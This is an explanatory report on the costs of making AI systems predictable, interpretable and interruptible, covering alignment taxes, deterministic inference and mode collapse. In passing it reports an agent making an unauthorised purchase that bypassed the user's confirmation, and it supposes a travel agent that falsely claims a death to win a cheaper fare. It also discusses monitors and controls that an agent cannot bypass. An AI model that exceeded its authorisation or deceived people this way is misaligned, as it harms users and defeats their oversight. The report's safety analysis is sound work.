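# What predictability, interpretability and interruptibility cost in AI systems: creativity, inference and architecture

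## What do predictability, interpretability and interruptibility mean, and what can they cost?

Predictability, interpretability and interruptibility make an artificial intelligence (AI) system easier to keep safe. A system is predictable to the extent that people can anticipate its behaviour, or at least the quality and safety of its results. It is interpretable to the extent that people can understand why it produced an output, either from its internal workings or from its written reasoning. It is interruptible if authorised people can pause, redirect and stop it, and where possible reverse what it has done, and the system cannot prevent them.

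Predictability, interpretability and interruptibility each have drawbacks. They may reduce creativity, meaning varied and original output. They may also add computation and waiting time to inference, which is the running of a trained model, or require additions to the architecture, meaning here extra components around the model. Researchers mostly study the properties separately, on different models and with different tests, so adding one study's loss to another's gives a number that describes no actual system.

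### Three properties of a travel agent

A company might use an AI agent to plan and book business travel. An employee types "Chicago, Tuesday to Thursday, near the conference centre", and a few minutes later the agent emails them an itinerary and charges the company card.

Such an agent could be predictable without being interpretable or interruptible. After a few hundred trips, the travel office knows that it does well on direct flights, does badly on any trip that needs a visa, and never exceeds the budget. Nobody knows why it does badly on visa trips, because it runs on a large neural network that no one in the company can interpret. Once the employee presses "book", nobody can cancel the purchase.

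Another agent might be interpretable but neither predictable nor interruptible. It writes an accurate account of every choice, which engineers can check against the model's internal state. But the choice depends on so many small things (the wording of the request, a fare that changed a minute ago) that nobody can tell beforehand which of forty hotels it will pick, or whether the hotel will be any good. It also buys immediately, which leaves no time to stop it.

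An agent could also be unpredictable and hard to interpret yet interruptible. An office that uses such an agent to book travel can stop or reverse its purchases if the office holds each booking for an hour before payment, buys refundable fares, and can freeze the card from a system that the agent cannot reach.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "validity indicators", which are measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. A system can be predictable in this sense and still produce original work. In one of the paper's examples, a client wants a marketing speech to be original, even surprising, but also wants to know in advance whether it will follow the outline, avoid offence and sell the product. The paper also uses the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver its parcel to distinguish explaining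 a failure afterwards from predicting it beforehand.

Consistency is different from predictability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call an agent consistent if it behaves the same way when someone runs the same task repeatedly. They use "predictability" more narrowly than above, to mean whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual rate of success. An AI travel agent that fails on every trip requiring a visa while reporting 95 per cent confidence is consistent, but its predictability in their sense is poor. They add that taking the same steps every time may be less desirable in open-ended creative work.

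Usage of "interruptibility" also varies. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use it for an operator's ability to intervene and halt a system, and use "corrigibility" for the ability to modify the system or update its goals. This report uses "interruptibility" more broadly to include undoing what the system did, because halting an AI travel agent after it has paid does not bring the money back. A control that the agent can bypass does not count. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked in a web browser, made an unauthorised purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation.

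### How a language model runs

Most of the costs make sense only with some idea of what happens inside such an agent.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. A forward pass is one run from the input through the network's layers to the probabilities. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute.

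Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the pick. If the model gives token *i* a score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The best way from Paris to London is by", and the candidates "train", "plane" and "ferry" have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5, "train" rises to 87 per cent and "ferry" falls below 2 per cent. At 2, "train" falls to 51 per cent and "ferry" rises to 19 per cent. A low temperature makes the output more repeatable but less varied, which is the simplest case of a trade-off between predictability and creativity.

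A model normally needs a separate forward pass for each token, so longer outputs cost more money. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning (its chain of thought) before a 200-token itinerary, it performs eleven times as many passes as the itinerary alone would need. The user notices this as latency, the wait for the first token or between tokens. The operator also cares about throughput, the number of tokens or requests the hardware completes per second across all users. Latency and throughput can conflict because processing many requests in one batch raises throughput but may lengthen each user's wait.

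Developers first train a base model, which can only continue text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples, preference judgements and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good outputs). The base model has much of the variety that the assistant lacks.

An agent adds tools to a model. The model still produces only text, but some of that text is a tool call, which is a structured request such as "search flights, Boston to Chicago, 12 May". A program outside the model executes the request and feeds the result back as new input. This program is what spends the company's money, so it is a natural place for a safeguard.

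One common safeguard is a monitor, a separate model or program that checks an AI model's work. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* lists a monitor's possible sources of evidence as the prompt, the agent's actions, its final output, its activations and now its chain of thought. A monitor that works from activations may use a probe, a small classifier that reads them while the model runs.

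### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term alignment tax, or safety tax, for what developers give up by building a safer system instead of a less safe one. markovial and Dakara, in their entry on the term at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, warn that the word "tax" can mislead because it covers developers' time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money. They expect the actual tax to fall between two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system removes all of its performance, so people must choose between an unaligned system and none.

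The entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with two responses. One is to get companies and governments to pay the tax, which means accepting the extra cost and holding a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce the tax, either by favouring kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or by making the existing kinds easier to align. An industry rule that every booking agent must hold purchases for an hour would get the tax paid, and software that made the hold easier to operate would reduce it. People need less persuading to accept a safeguard when the tax is small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) predicts that developers will adopt a safety technique more readily when it is simple to implement and reduces general capability only slightly.

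When an alignment tax applies matters as much as its size. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, distinguished three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Development taxes are the researchers' time, the computation and the pay for human feedback. Time-to-deployment taxes are the delay before a finished base model becomes a product. Performance taxes are whatever the aligned model does worse than an unaligned baseline. His rough guess was that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3, the model underneath it. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time he wrote, with the infrastructure in place, it took about three. Developers bear the development and time-to-deployment taxes once per model, while a performance tax applies to every request.

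Because of this distinction, which safeguard costs more depends on how many bookings the travel agent handles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit of the agent costs $200,000 and a monitor costs 3 cents per booking. Over 10,000 bookings, the audit costs $20 per booking, far more than the monitor. Over ten million, it costs 2 cents, less than the monitor. Work done once in training can still cause recurring losses, though. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, discuss removing a dangerous capability from a model, and caution that this may impair beneficial uses too much to be practical. The developer would remove the capability once, but users would be affected every time they needed the missing knowledge.

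Leike also proposed a common unit for these taxes by converting lost performance into extra computation at inference. If the aligned model needs T per cent more computation to recover the performance it lost, the tax is T per cent. Having to run the model twice on every task and keep the better answer is a 100 per cent tax. (For four runs on a tenth of all tasks he gives 40 per cent, but counting only the additional runs, as in the other example, gives 30.) The conversion works only where extra attempts recover the loss and somebody can tell which attempt is best.

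The alignment tax can be negative. Leike notes that human evaluators significantly preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. He adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may have their own alignment tax. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported mitigating most of the performance losses from fine-tuning, which would otherwise have counted as an alignment tax.

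### Properties against costs

People usually pair predictability with creativity, interpretability with inference, and interruptibility with architecture. Those pairs fill only the diagonal of the table below.

| | Creativity | Inference | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictability** | Fewer unusual itineraries | Several drafts of each trip | A second model that forecasts success |
| **Interpretability** | Only choices that readable rules allow | Long written reasoning, and a monitor to read it | Access to activations and full reasoning |
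| **Interruptibility** | Little, unless only reversible trips are allowed | Waiting for approval; saving the agent's state | Stop control, payment holds, refunds |

The travel agent can be made more predictable by having it draft the same trip five times and book only if the drafts agree, but this uses more inference. The company can also add a second model that reads each request and estimates, before the agent starts, whether the booking will go well. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes this kind of separate predictor. It makes the architecture more complex, because somebody has to build and host the predictor and revise it when the agent changes.

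The design choices that make a system interpretable also limit its creativity. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list several, including restricting the system's range of behaviour and confining it to concepts and rules that people understand. An agent that may weigh only price, distance and departure time will never suggest that two colleagues from opposite coasts meet in Denver instead.

Interpretability also restricts the choice of architecture, especially for companies that rent their model. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, and even the written reasoning may be unavailable. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues vendors' documentation, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models gave customers summaries instead of the raw chain of thought. A travel company that wants the full record may have to run an open model on its own machines.

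Interruptibility affects inference mostly by making the agent wait. If a manager must approve each purchase, the agent sits idle and the fare may rise. It is doubtful whether interruptibility reduces creativity. A stop button doesn't change the next-token probabilities, so it doesn't make a plan less original. Creativity suffers only when designers keep actions reversible by restricting what the agent may do, for instance by excluding a night train because its berths are non-refundable.

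### Which alternative to measure against

Each of these costs is measured against an alternative system, so its size depends on which alternative is chosen. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) defines the safety tax as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system rather than an "equivalent but unaligned" one. This cost is hard to measure because often nobody has built the equivalent system.

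Researchers can sometimes test a model with and without a safeguard. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic's researchers tested their models with and without a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. They found a small loss in performance overall, and the larger models' performance hardly changed. Safety training is harder to remove because it is built into the model's weights. To approximate models without it, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, edited the weights of four models to disable the internal direction that drives refusals, leaving most other abilities intact. They then gave the original and edited versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, in six languages, and had another model judge which answer was more helpful. Their "Safety Cost" is the share of comparisons that the edited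 version wins.

Scoring only the original model could not have shown this loss, because poor answers in Thai might come from safety training or from weak Thai. Counting refusals would not have been enough either. On two of the three question sets, the two versions refused at nearly the same rate in most settings, and much of the loss was in answers that complied but gave less usable information.

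A looser comparison is between the base model and the finished assistant. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of alignment tax for the largest model in each of six families. Accuracy on linguistic tests, averaged over 101 languages, fell by 1.0 to 9.5 percentage points after post-training. The drop reflects everything post-training does, including teaching the model to follow instructions, so it should not all be attributed to safety.

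Whether making a model checkable appears to raise or lower its accuracy depends on what it is compared with. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model to solve school mathematics problems in a form that a weaker model could check. It got 22.3 per cent right, up from 9.6 per cent before training, but nearly 35 points below the 57.0 per cent that the same model reached when trained only for correct answers. When Kim and Lee left that correct solver unchanged and trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions, accuracy was 56.9 per cent, though this requires running a second model after the first. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow.

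The alternative can also be a different model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning at greater length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more computation at inference, which the paper calls a monitorability tax. Because capability is roughly equal in this comparison, the extra computation is the only tradeoff.

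The last alternative is to deploy nothing. A travel office without an agent relies on clerks, who might need half an hour per trip. An agent that waits ten minutes for a manager's approval is slower than one that buys at once, but still faster than a clerk. If the company would never give its card to software it could not stop, the agent that buys at once was not an option, and the ten-minute wait should be compared with the clerk's half hour.

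## Which kinds of predictability cost something?

When people call an AI system predictable, they may mean that they know what it will output, that they know whether the output will be good or safe, or that the same input always produces the same output. Suppose a publisher uses a language model to write bedtime stories. If an editor can predict the output, she can write down the plot before the model does. If she can predict only its validity (its quality or safety), she knows that the story will suit a five-year-old, though she can't name the plot. If the system is repeatable, or "consistent" in Rabanser and colleagues' terminology, the same request tomorrow will produce the same story, word for word.

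Predicting the output itself is the only kind of predictability that conflicts with originality by definition, because a plot the editor could have written down in advance doesn't surprise her. Predicting that the story will contain no gore leaves the plot open, and a repeatable story is as surprising on first reading as any other. Repeatability does let the editor know an output beforehand if she has already run the model and kept the result, but the model came up with the plot in that earlier run.

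### Predicting whether the result will be good

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines validity prediction mathematically. A system's expected validity is its average score on some measure, such as the share of journeys that a self-driving car completes safely. The paper imagines six cars, A to F, each with an expected validity of 62.5 per cent. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, car B's on how foggy the weather is, and C's and D's on both. The results for E and F follow no simple pattern in bends or fog. The averages give no reason to choose one car over another, but a passenger who knows the road can tell when to take car A and when to avoid it, which isn't possible with car E.

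The paper defines unpredictability as the lowest expected loss that any predictor within a given budget can reach. For a single task, system and user, it is

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \right]$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the predictor's forecast of the validity $V$ when system $s$ performs task $i$ for user $u$, and $v$ is the validity that people observe. $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the family of predictors that fit within budget $b$, which may limit computation, data or the number of features. $S$ is a loss that is lowest on average for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

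One such loss is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a probability of 0.7, the best possible forecast is 0.7. The event happens seven times in ten, with a loss of 0.3², and doesn't happen three times in ten, with a loss of 0.7². The average loss is 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21, and no forecaster can reduce it further because it comes from chance. A forecaster who always gave the event a probability of 1 would have an average loss of 0.3.

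If each car journey either succeeds or fails, a passenger who forecasts 62.5 per cent every time has a loss of about 0.23 with any of the six cars. Knowing the road reduces the loss greatly for car A and hardly at all for car E. Car C is hard to predict for someone who knows only the road, but easier for someone who also knows about the fog. A developer can therefore make a system more predictable by using a better predictor, without changing the system or what it produces.

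The predictor's main use is to find the validity envelope, the largest set of conditions in which expected validity stays above a chosen minimum and the predictor's loss stays below a chosen maximum. Car A's envelope might be all the straighter roads. Keeping the car within that envelope limits where it can go, since it stays in the garage when the route is too winding.

That loss can be small. In an experiment the paper describes, researchers used versions of GPT-3 to reformat messy data, and trained a small separate model to predict which tasks GPT-3 would get wrong. By refusing every task with an estimated chance of success below 1 per cent, they avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. Among the remaining tasks, the share of correct answers rose from 55.2 to 69.2 per cent. GPT-3's own confidence was a somewhat better guide (for the largest version,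 a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.125), but the researchers had to run GPT-3 on every task to obtain it, whereas the separate model let them refuse tasks without running GPT-3 on them.

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so predictability is not worth having for its own sake. Buyers may have to choose between accuracy and predictability. In a competition for agents that perform tasks from animal psychology, the entry Sparklemotion was more accurate than the entry Juohmaru but much harder to predict. A buyer who chose Juohmaru for its predictability would accept more failures in exchange for knowing better when to expect them.

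The publisher can treat its story generator in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that editors have read thousands of past stories and found that one in every 200 animal stories was unsuitable, and one in every ten war stories. The best forecast based on the subject alone has a Brier loss of 0.005 for animal stories and 0.09 for war stories. The forecast doesn't use the plot, so the plots can stay unpredictable. If the publisher offers only animal stories, it loses the war stories, but the animal stories are as varied as before. It could instead check each story after the model writes it, but this requires a monitor and wastes the computation spent on rejected stories.

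### Arguments that the conflict is real

Varshney and Varshney (2023), in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, argue that making a generative model safe must make it less creative. Their abstract reads, in full, "Safety is banal." They define creativity as producing something both good and novel, and measure novelty by how far a new work shifts the distribution of existing ones. If a share $p_k$ of the existing works is of kind $k$, and the share becomes $q_k$ once the new work joins them, the shift is the relative entropy

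$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

In a library of nine dragon stories and one ghost story, another dragon story has a novelty of about 0.0005, a second ghost story 0.026, and the first story about a lighthouse keeper 0.095.

The argument is that when a system creates by recombining familiar ideas, as Varshney and Varshney take generative models to do, higher quality means lower novelty on average. A curve therefore bounds the combinations of quality and novelty the system can achieve. Requiring works to be safe adds a constraint, which shrinks the region under the curve and makes creativity harder.

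Removing options can never improve the best one available, but it may leave it unchanged. If the publisher bans gore, and the most novel good story about a hedgehog contains none, that story is still allowed. How much novelty is lost depends on how many of the best works are unsafe, and the argument includes no figure for that. The argument also concerns the best that any system could do. A real story generator probably falls short of this, partly because post-training narrows its range, so a rule that keeps it away from the plots it uses most often might make its stories more novel. Varshney and Varshney themselves note that people are often more creative under constraints.

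Their conclusion is about making works safe, not predicting whether they are safe. An editor who predicts that one war story in ten will be unsuitable loses stories only if she acts on that prediction. Varshney and Varshney also expect the conflict between safety and creativity to matter little in practice, because applications that need safety, such as writing boilerplate, tend not to need creativity. Some applications do need both, such as writing bedtime stories.

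Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goals. He offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the premise that the system is smarter than any person.

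The doubtful premise is that predicting a system's decisions requires being as intelligent as the system. This is plausible for predicting every decision in every situation, but some individual decisions are easier to predict. A beginner can often predict what a world-class chess program will play when it has checkmate in one move. The premise also fails if the predictor may use tools. Someone with a copy of the system that always gives the same output for the same input could run the copy first and read off the answer, which takes no great intelligence. So the proof shows at most that an unaided person can't predict everything the system does.

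Yampolskiy concedes that people can still do better than chance at predicting such a system, and that outcomes may be easier to predict than actions. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew that it would try to win, even though they did not know which moves it would make. He also cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes are predictable at a coarser level of description even though nobody can work out their exact course without running them. It may therefore be possible to predict whether an output will be valid even when there is no hope of predicting the output itself.

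Yampolskiy's argument still poses a problem for safety, because many routes lead to any goal and he holds that most of them are unsafe. A company may be sure that its travel agent will get an employee to Chicago on time, yet not foresee that the agent will get a cheaper fare by falsely claiming that a grandmother has died. The company could also predict whether the agent will book honestly, but somebody has to think of that first. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be completely safe, though people can make it safer.

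People who insist on knowing every action in advance, and have only their own reasoning to go by, must therefore limit the system to actions they could have worked out themselves. This may be acceptable for a travel booking, but it defeats the purpose of asking for a bedtime story.

### Fixed formats and fixed workflows

Developers can make part of an output predictable by fixing its format. One method is constrained decoding, in which software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. In the earlier Paris-to-London example, a booking form that accepts only planes and ferries would raise "plane" from 24 to 73 per cent and "ferry" from 9 to 27. The output would always fit the form, but the model's most probable answer, "train", would be impossible. Adding a field marked "other" would allow "train" again, though a person or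 another program would then have to handle free text.

A form can also stop a model from reasoning before it answers. Because the model writes tokens in order, a form that asks for the hotel first and the reasons afterwards makes it choose before it has written any reasons. Putting the reasons first lets them influence the choice, but the user waits longer to see which hotel the model chose.

In a fixed workflow, the developer's code determines the order of the steps, and the model only carries them out. A travel-booking agent might search for flights, choose one, search for hotels, choose one, and pay. The company knows how many times the agent will call the model, so it can forecast the cost, and it knows where to put a check before payment. But if Tuesday's flights are full, the agent can't try the train or ask whether Wednesday would do unless the developer has written that branch. This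 limitation matters mainly for unusual trips.

The company can't tell from a fixed form whether a booking will be good. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a classifier that assigns the same label to everything. Anyone can predict its output, but predicting where it will be wrong requires solving the original classification problem. Similarly, a booking form may always have a hotel's name in the right box, even if the hotel has closed.

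### Getting the same output twice

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same request should produce the same text, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 80 different answers from sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

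This happens because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the result is 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. A forward pass contains a vast number of such sums.

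Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in a language model's output to changes in the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. A common explanation is that the many processors on a graphics chip (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in a different order each time. The lab rejects this for language models because the forward pass doesn't normally use operations that depend on the finishing order. When the same chip multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

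The size of the batch affects the order of addition because the software chooses the fastest way to divide the work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers on a chip with two processors. If a request is alone, each processor adds two of its numbers and the chip combines the halves, giving (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, both processors have enough work without splitting any sum, so each processor adds all four numbers of a request in turn, giving ((a + b) + c) + d. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the user can't see.

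The differences in the scores are tiny and usually don't change which token is chosen, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under a realistic load. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but the two texts rarely matched again after it. The risk is greater for models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a rounding difference early in the chain of thought can lead to different reasoning and affect accuracy, and that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change the answers.

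Batch-invariant computation stops other users' requests from affecting an answer by adding each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical. It loses some speed because no single order is fastest for every batch. Splitting the sums helps when there are few requests and some processors would otherwise be idle, but it adds unnecessary work when there are many.

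Measurements of the cost differ widely:

- Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short texts with a small model in 26 seconds using the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.
- SGLang, a similar program, has a deterministic mode that LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes as building on that work. Gond and colleagues found that it reduced throughput by 24 to 36 per cent. At 12 requests per second, the median time to complete a request rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds.
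- Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode on three large models and found that throughput fell by up to 74 per cent.
- *EigenAI* (2026) reports an increase in latency of only about 1.8 per cent for its own deterministic system.

Much of this spread probably reflects how well engineers have tuned the code. For matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time, *EigenAI* reports 95 to 99 per cent of the speed of the chip maker's own software. Gond and colleagues found that Thinking Machines Lab's version, which the lab had not tried hard to optimise, was 63 per cent slower than the standard one. Tuning also takes work, and code tuned for one chip or model may need rewriting for the next.

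Operators can also avoid slowing every request to provide a guarantee that few users need. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang served eleven requests, one of which had to be repeatable. That request forced the whole batch onto the slower code, and throughput fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. Their system, LLM-42, first generates text in the ordinary fast way. For requests that must be repeatable, it then recomputes the tokens in blocks of fixed size. Where the two versions differ, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. In the same test, LLM-42's throughput was 911 tokens per second. Even when every request had to be repeatable, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads.

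CoRun keeps the fast code and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt on its own, then generates the answers in batches of 256, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. Its throughput was 15 to 324 per cent higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But when a server has few requests, most of the computation goes to dummy tokens. With only one real request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant code once the batch had more than 64 places. It therefore suits a laboratory running thousands of tests better than a chatbot during quiet hours.

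Removing the effect of batch size may not make a model's output repeatable, because a server can also change the order of addition by dividing a long prompt into pieces or reusing stored results from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang for such effects by comparing the models' scores bit by bit. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison with a Llama model, but all four had mismatches in every category of test with a Gemma model. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text, but it means the mode can't guarantee the same text. Their own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved, under stated assumptions, that it should. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than the standard modes of both programs.

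Repeatability has a benefit in reinforcement learning that offsets some of its drawbacks. One program often generates a model's answers while another updates the model, and rounding differences between the two can destabilize training. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through a run that didn't correct for these differences. Training went smoothly when the two programs' results matched bit for bit, although a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

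Making a model's output repeatable takes extra computation but needn't reduce variety. Gond and colleagues argue that operators should not impose determinism on creative work, which benefits from randomness. But the useful randomness comes from sampling at a temperature above zero, and software can make the sampling repeatable by generating its random numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines all the later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun with seeded sampling at a temperature of 0.6. For 32 prompts on each of three models, the output was the same whether a prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32, though they generated at most eight tokens per prompt. The publisher could give every bedtime story a new seed and record it. The stories would vary as much as before, and if a parent complained about one, the editors could run the same request with the same seed and study how the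 model came to write it.

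## How much variety do models lose in training, and can it be recovered?

A new seed gives the publisher a different bedtime story only if the model assigns a reasonable probability to more than one story, and after post-training it often doesn't. Researchers call this mode collapse (the mode is the most common value in a set). The model's output concentrates on a few typical answers even though many good ones exist. An editor who reads a thousand stories will notice the repetition, though a parent who asks for one a week may never do so.

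### How training for reward narrows the output

Much of post-training uses rewards. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer they would choose. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn more reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty keeps the model from drifting towards odd text that happens to score well. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, writes the goal as

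$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is an answer and $r$ is its reward. The model in training gives the answer a probability of $\pi$, and the reference model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

At the optimum, the quantity in brackets has the same value for every answer. If one answer had a higher value than the rest, shifting a little probability towards it would raise the total. Solving for the probabilities gives

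$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes them add up to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, aims at the same optimum.

Suppose the publisher's model chooses among four openings, and $\beta$ is 0.1:

| Opening | Probability before | Reward | Probability after |
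|---|---|---|---|
| A rabbit can't sleep | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.846 |
| A bear loses a mitten | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.086 |
| A ferry leaves without its captain | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.057 |
| A teapot runs for mayor | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.011 |

The rabbit's reward is only 0.2 higher than the bear's, but dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating turns this into a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds of a rabbit over a bear rise from 4:3 to nearly 10:1. The bear and the ferry have equal rewards, so their ratio stays at 3:2, though both become rare.

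The effective number of options, which is the exponential of the entropy, summarises the change:

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

This measure is 4 if four openings are equally likely and 1 if one of them is certain. Here it falls from about 3.6 to 1.8. With a $\beta$ of 1 it would fall only to 3.4, but the model would also learn less about what people like. The narrowing happens even if all four stories are good and the reward model scores each one accurately, because training turns small differences in average taste into large differences in probability.

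People's preference for the familiar makes the loss of variety worse. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the people who compare answers have a systematic preference for text that reads like what they already know, which it calls typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises evidence that people tend to choose answers that base models give a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

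Suppose the four stories are equally good, but each receives a bonus of $0.2 \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for familiarity. With $\beta$ still at 0.1, the formula raises every original probability to the third power, and after rescaling they become 64, 27, 8 and 1 per cent. The effective number of openings is now 2.4. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the reward model would only learn the bias more accurately.

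### Variety across answers and the quality of one answer

Researchers usually measure how much a set of answers varies by comparing their meanings. A separate model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The lower the average similarity between pairs of embeddings, the more varied the answers. Measures of novelty, such as Varshney and Varshney's relative entropy, instead compare an answer with existing works. Researchers also ask people to rate originality or to choose which text they prefer.

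Measures of quality and variety can disagree. A model that wrote the same excellent story every time would get top ratings from any parent who read it once, but it would have no variety. A model that produced random words would have a wide spread, but its output would be unreadable. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which started much of this research, help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. That similarity matters to a publisher that wants a hundred stories, but not to a family that wants one.

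Variety also matters for tasks with a right answer. According to *PRISM* (2026), models repeat the same solution patterns in reasoning problems, which limits the gain from sampling more answers. This weakens Leike's conversion of lost performance into extra computation, since extra attempts don't recover performance if they repeat the same mistake.

### How narrow the output is

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of everyday requests. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot, chose 100, and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They set the temperature to 1 and drew each token from the most probable ones that together made up 90 per cent of the probability.

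In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

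Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since fifty descriptions of a phone case all have the same subject. For scale, Jiang and colleagues give a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but they warn that this is not a matched baseline, because those answers are to different requests. Their similarity scores for finished models show how narrow the output is, but not how much variety the models had before post-training.

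West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base model Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions of each size. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models gave 7 far too often, and their distributions were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base model's. The base model also gave 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin.

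West and Potts then had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent was a program that could read the model's probabilities and play against its most likely move. Scores were the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. In hide-and-seek, a player who hid at random would score about 71. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51, and Meta's own post-trained version scored −38. West and Potts point out that becoming less unpredictable may be good for safety, because unpredictable strategies are mostly useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

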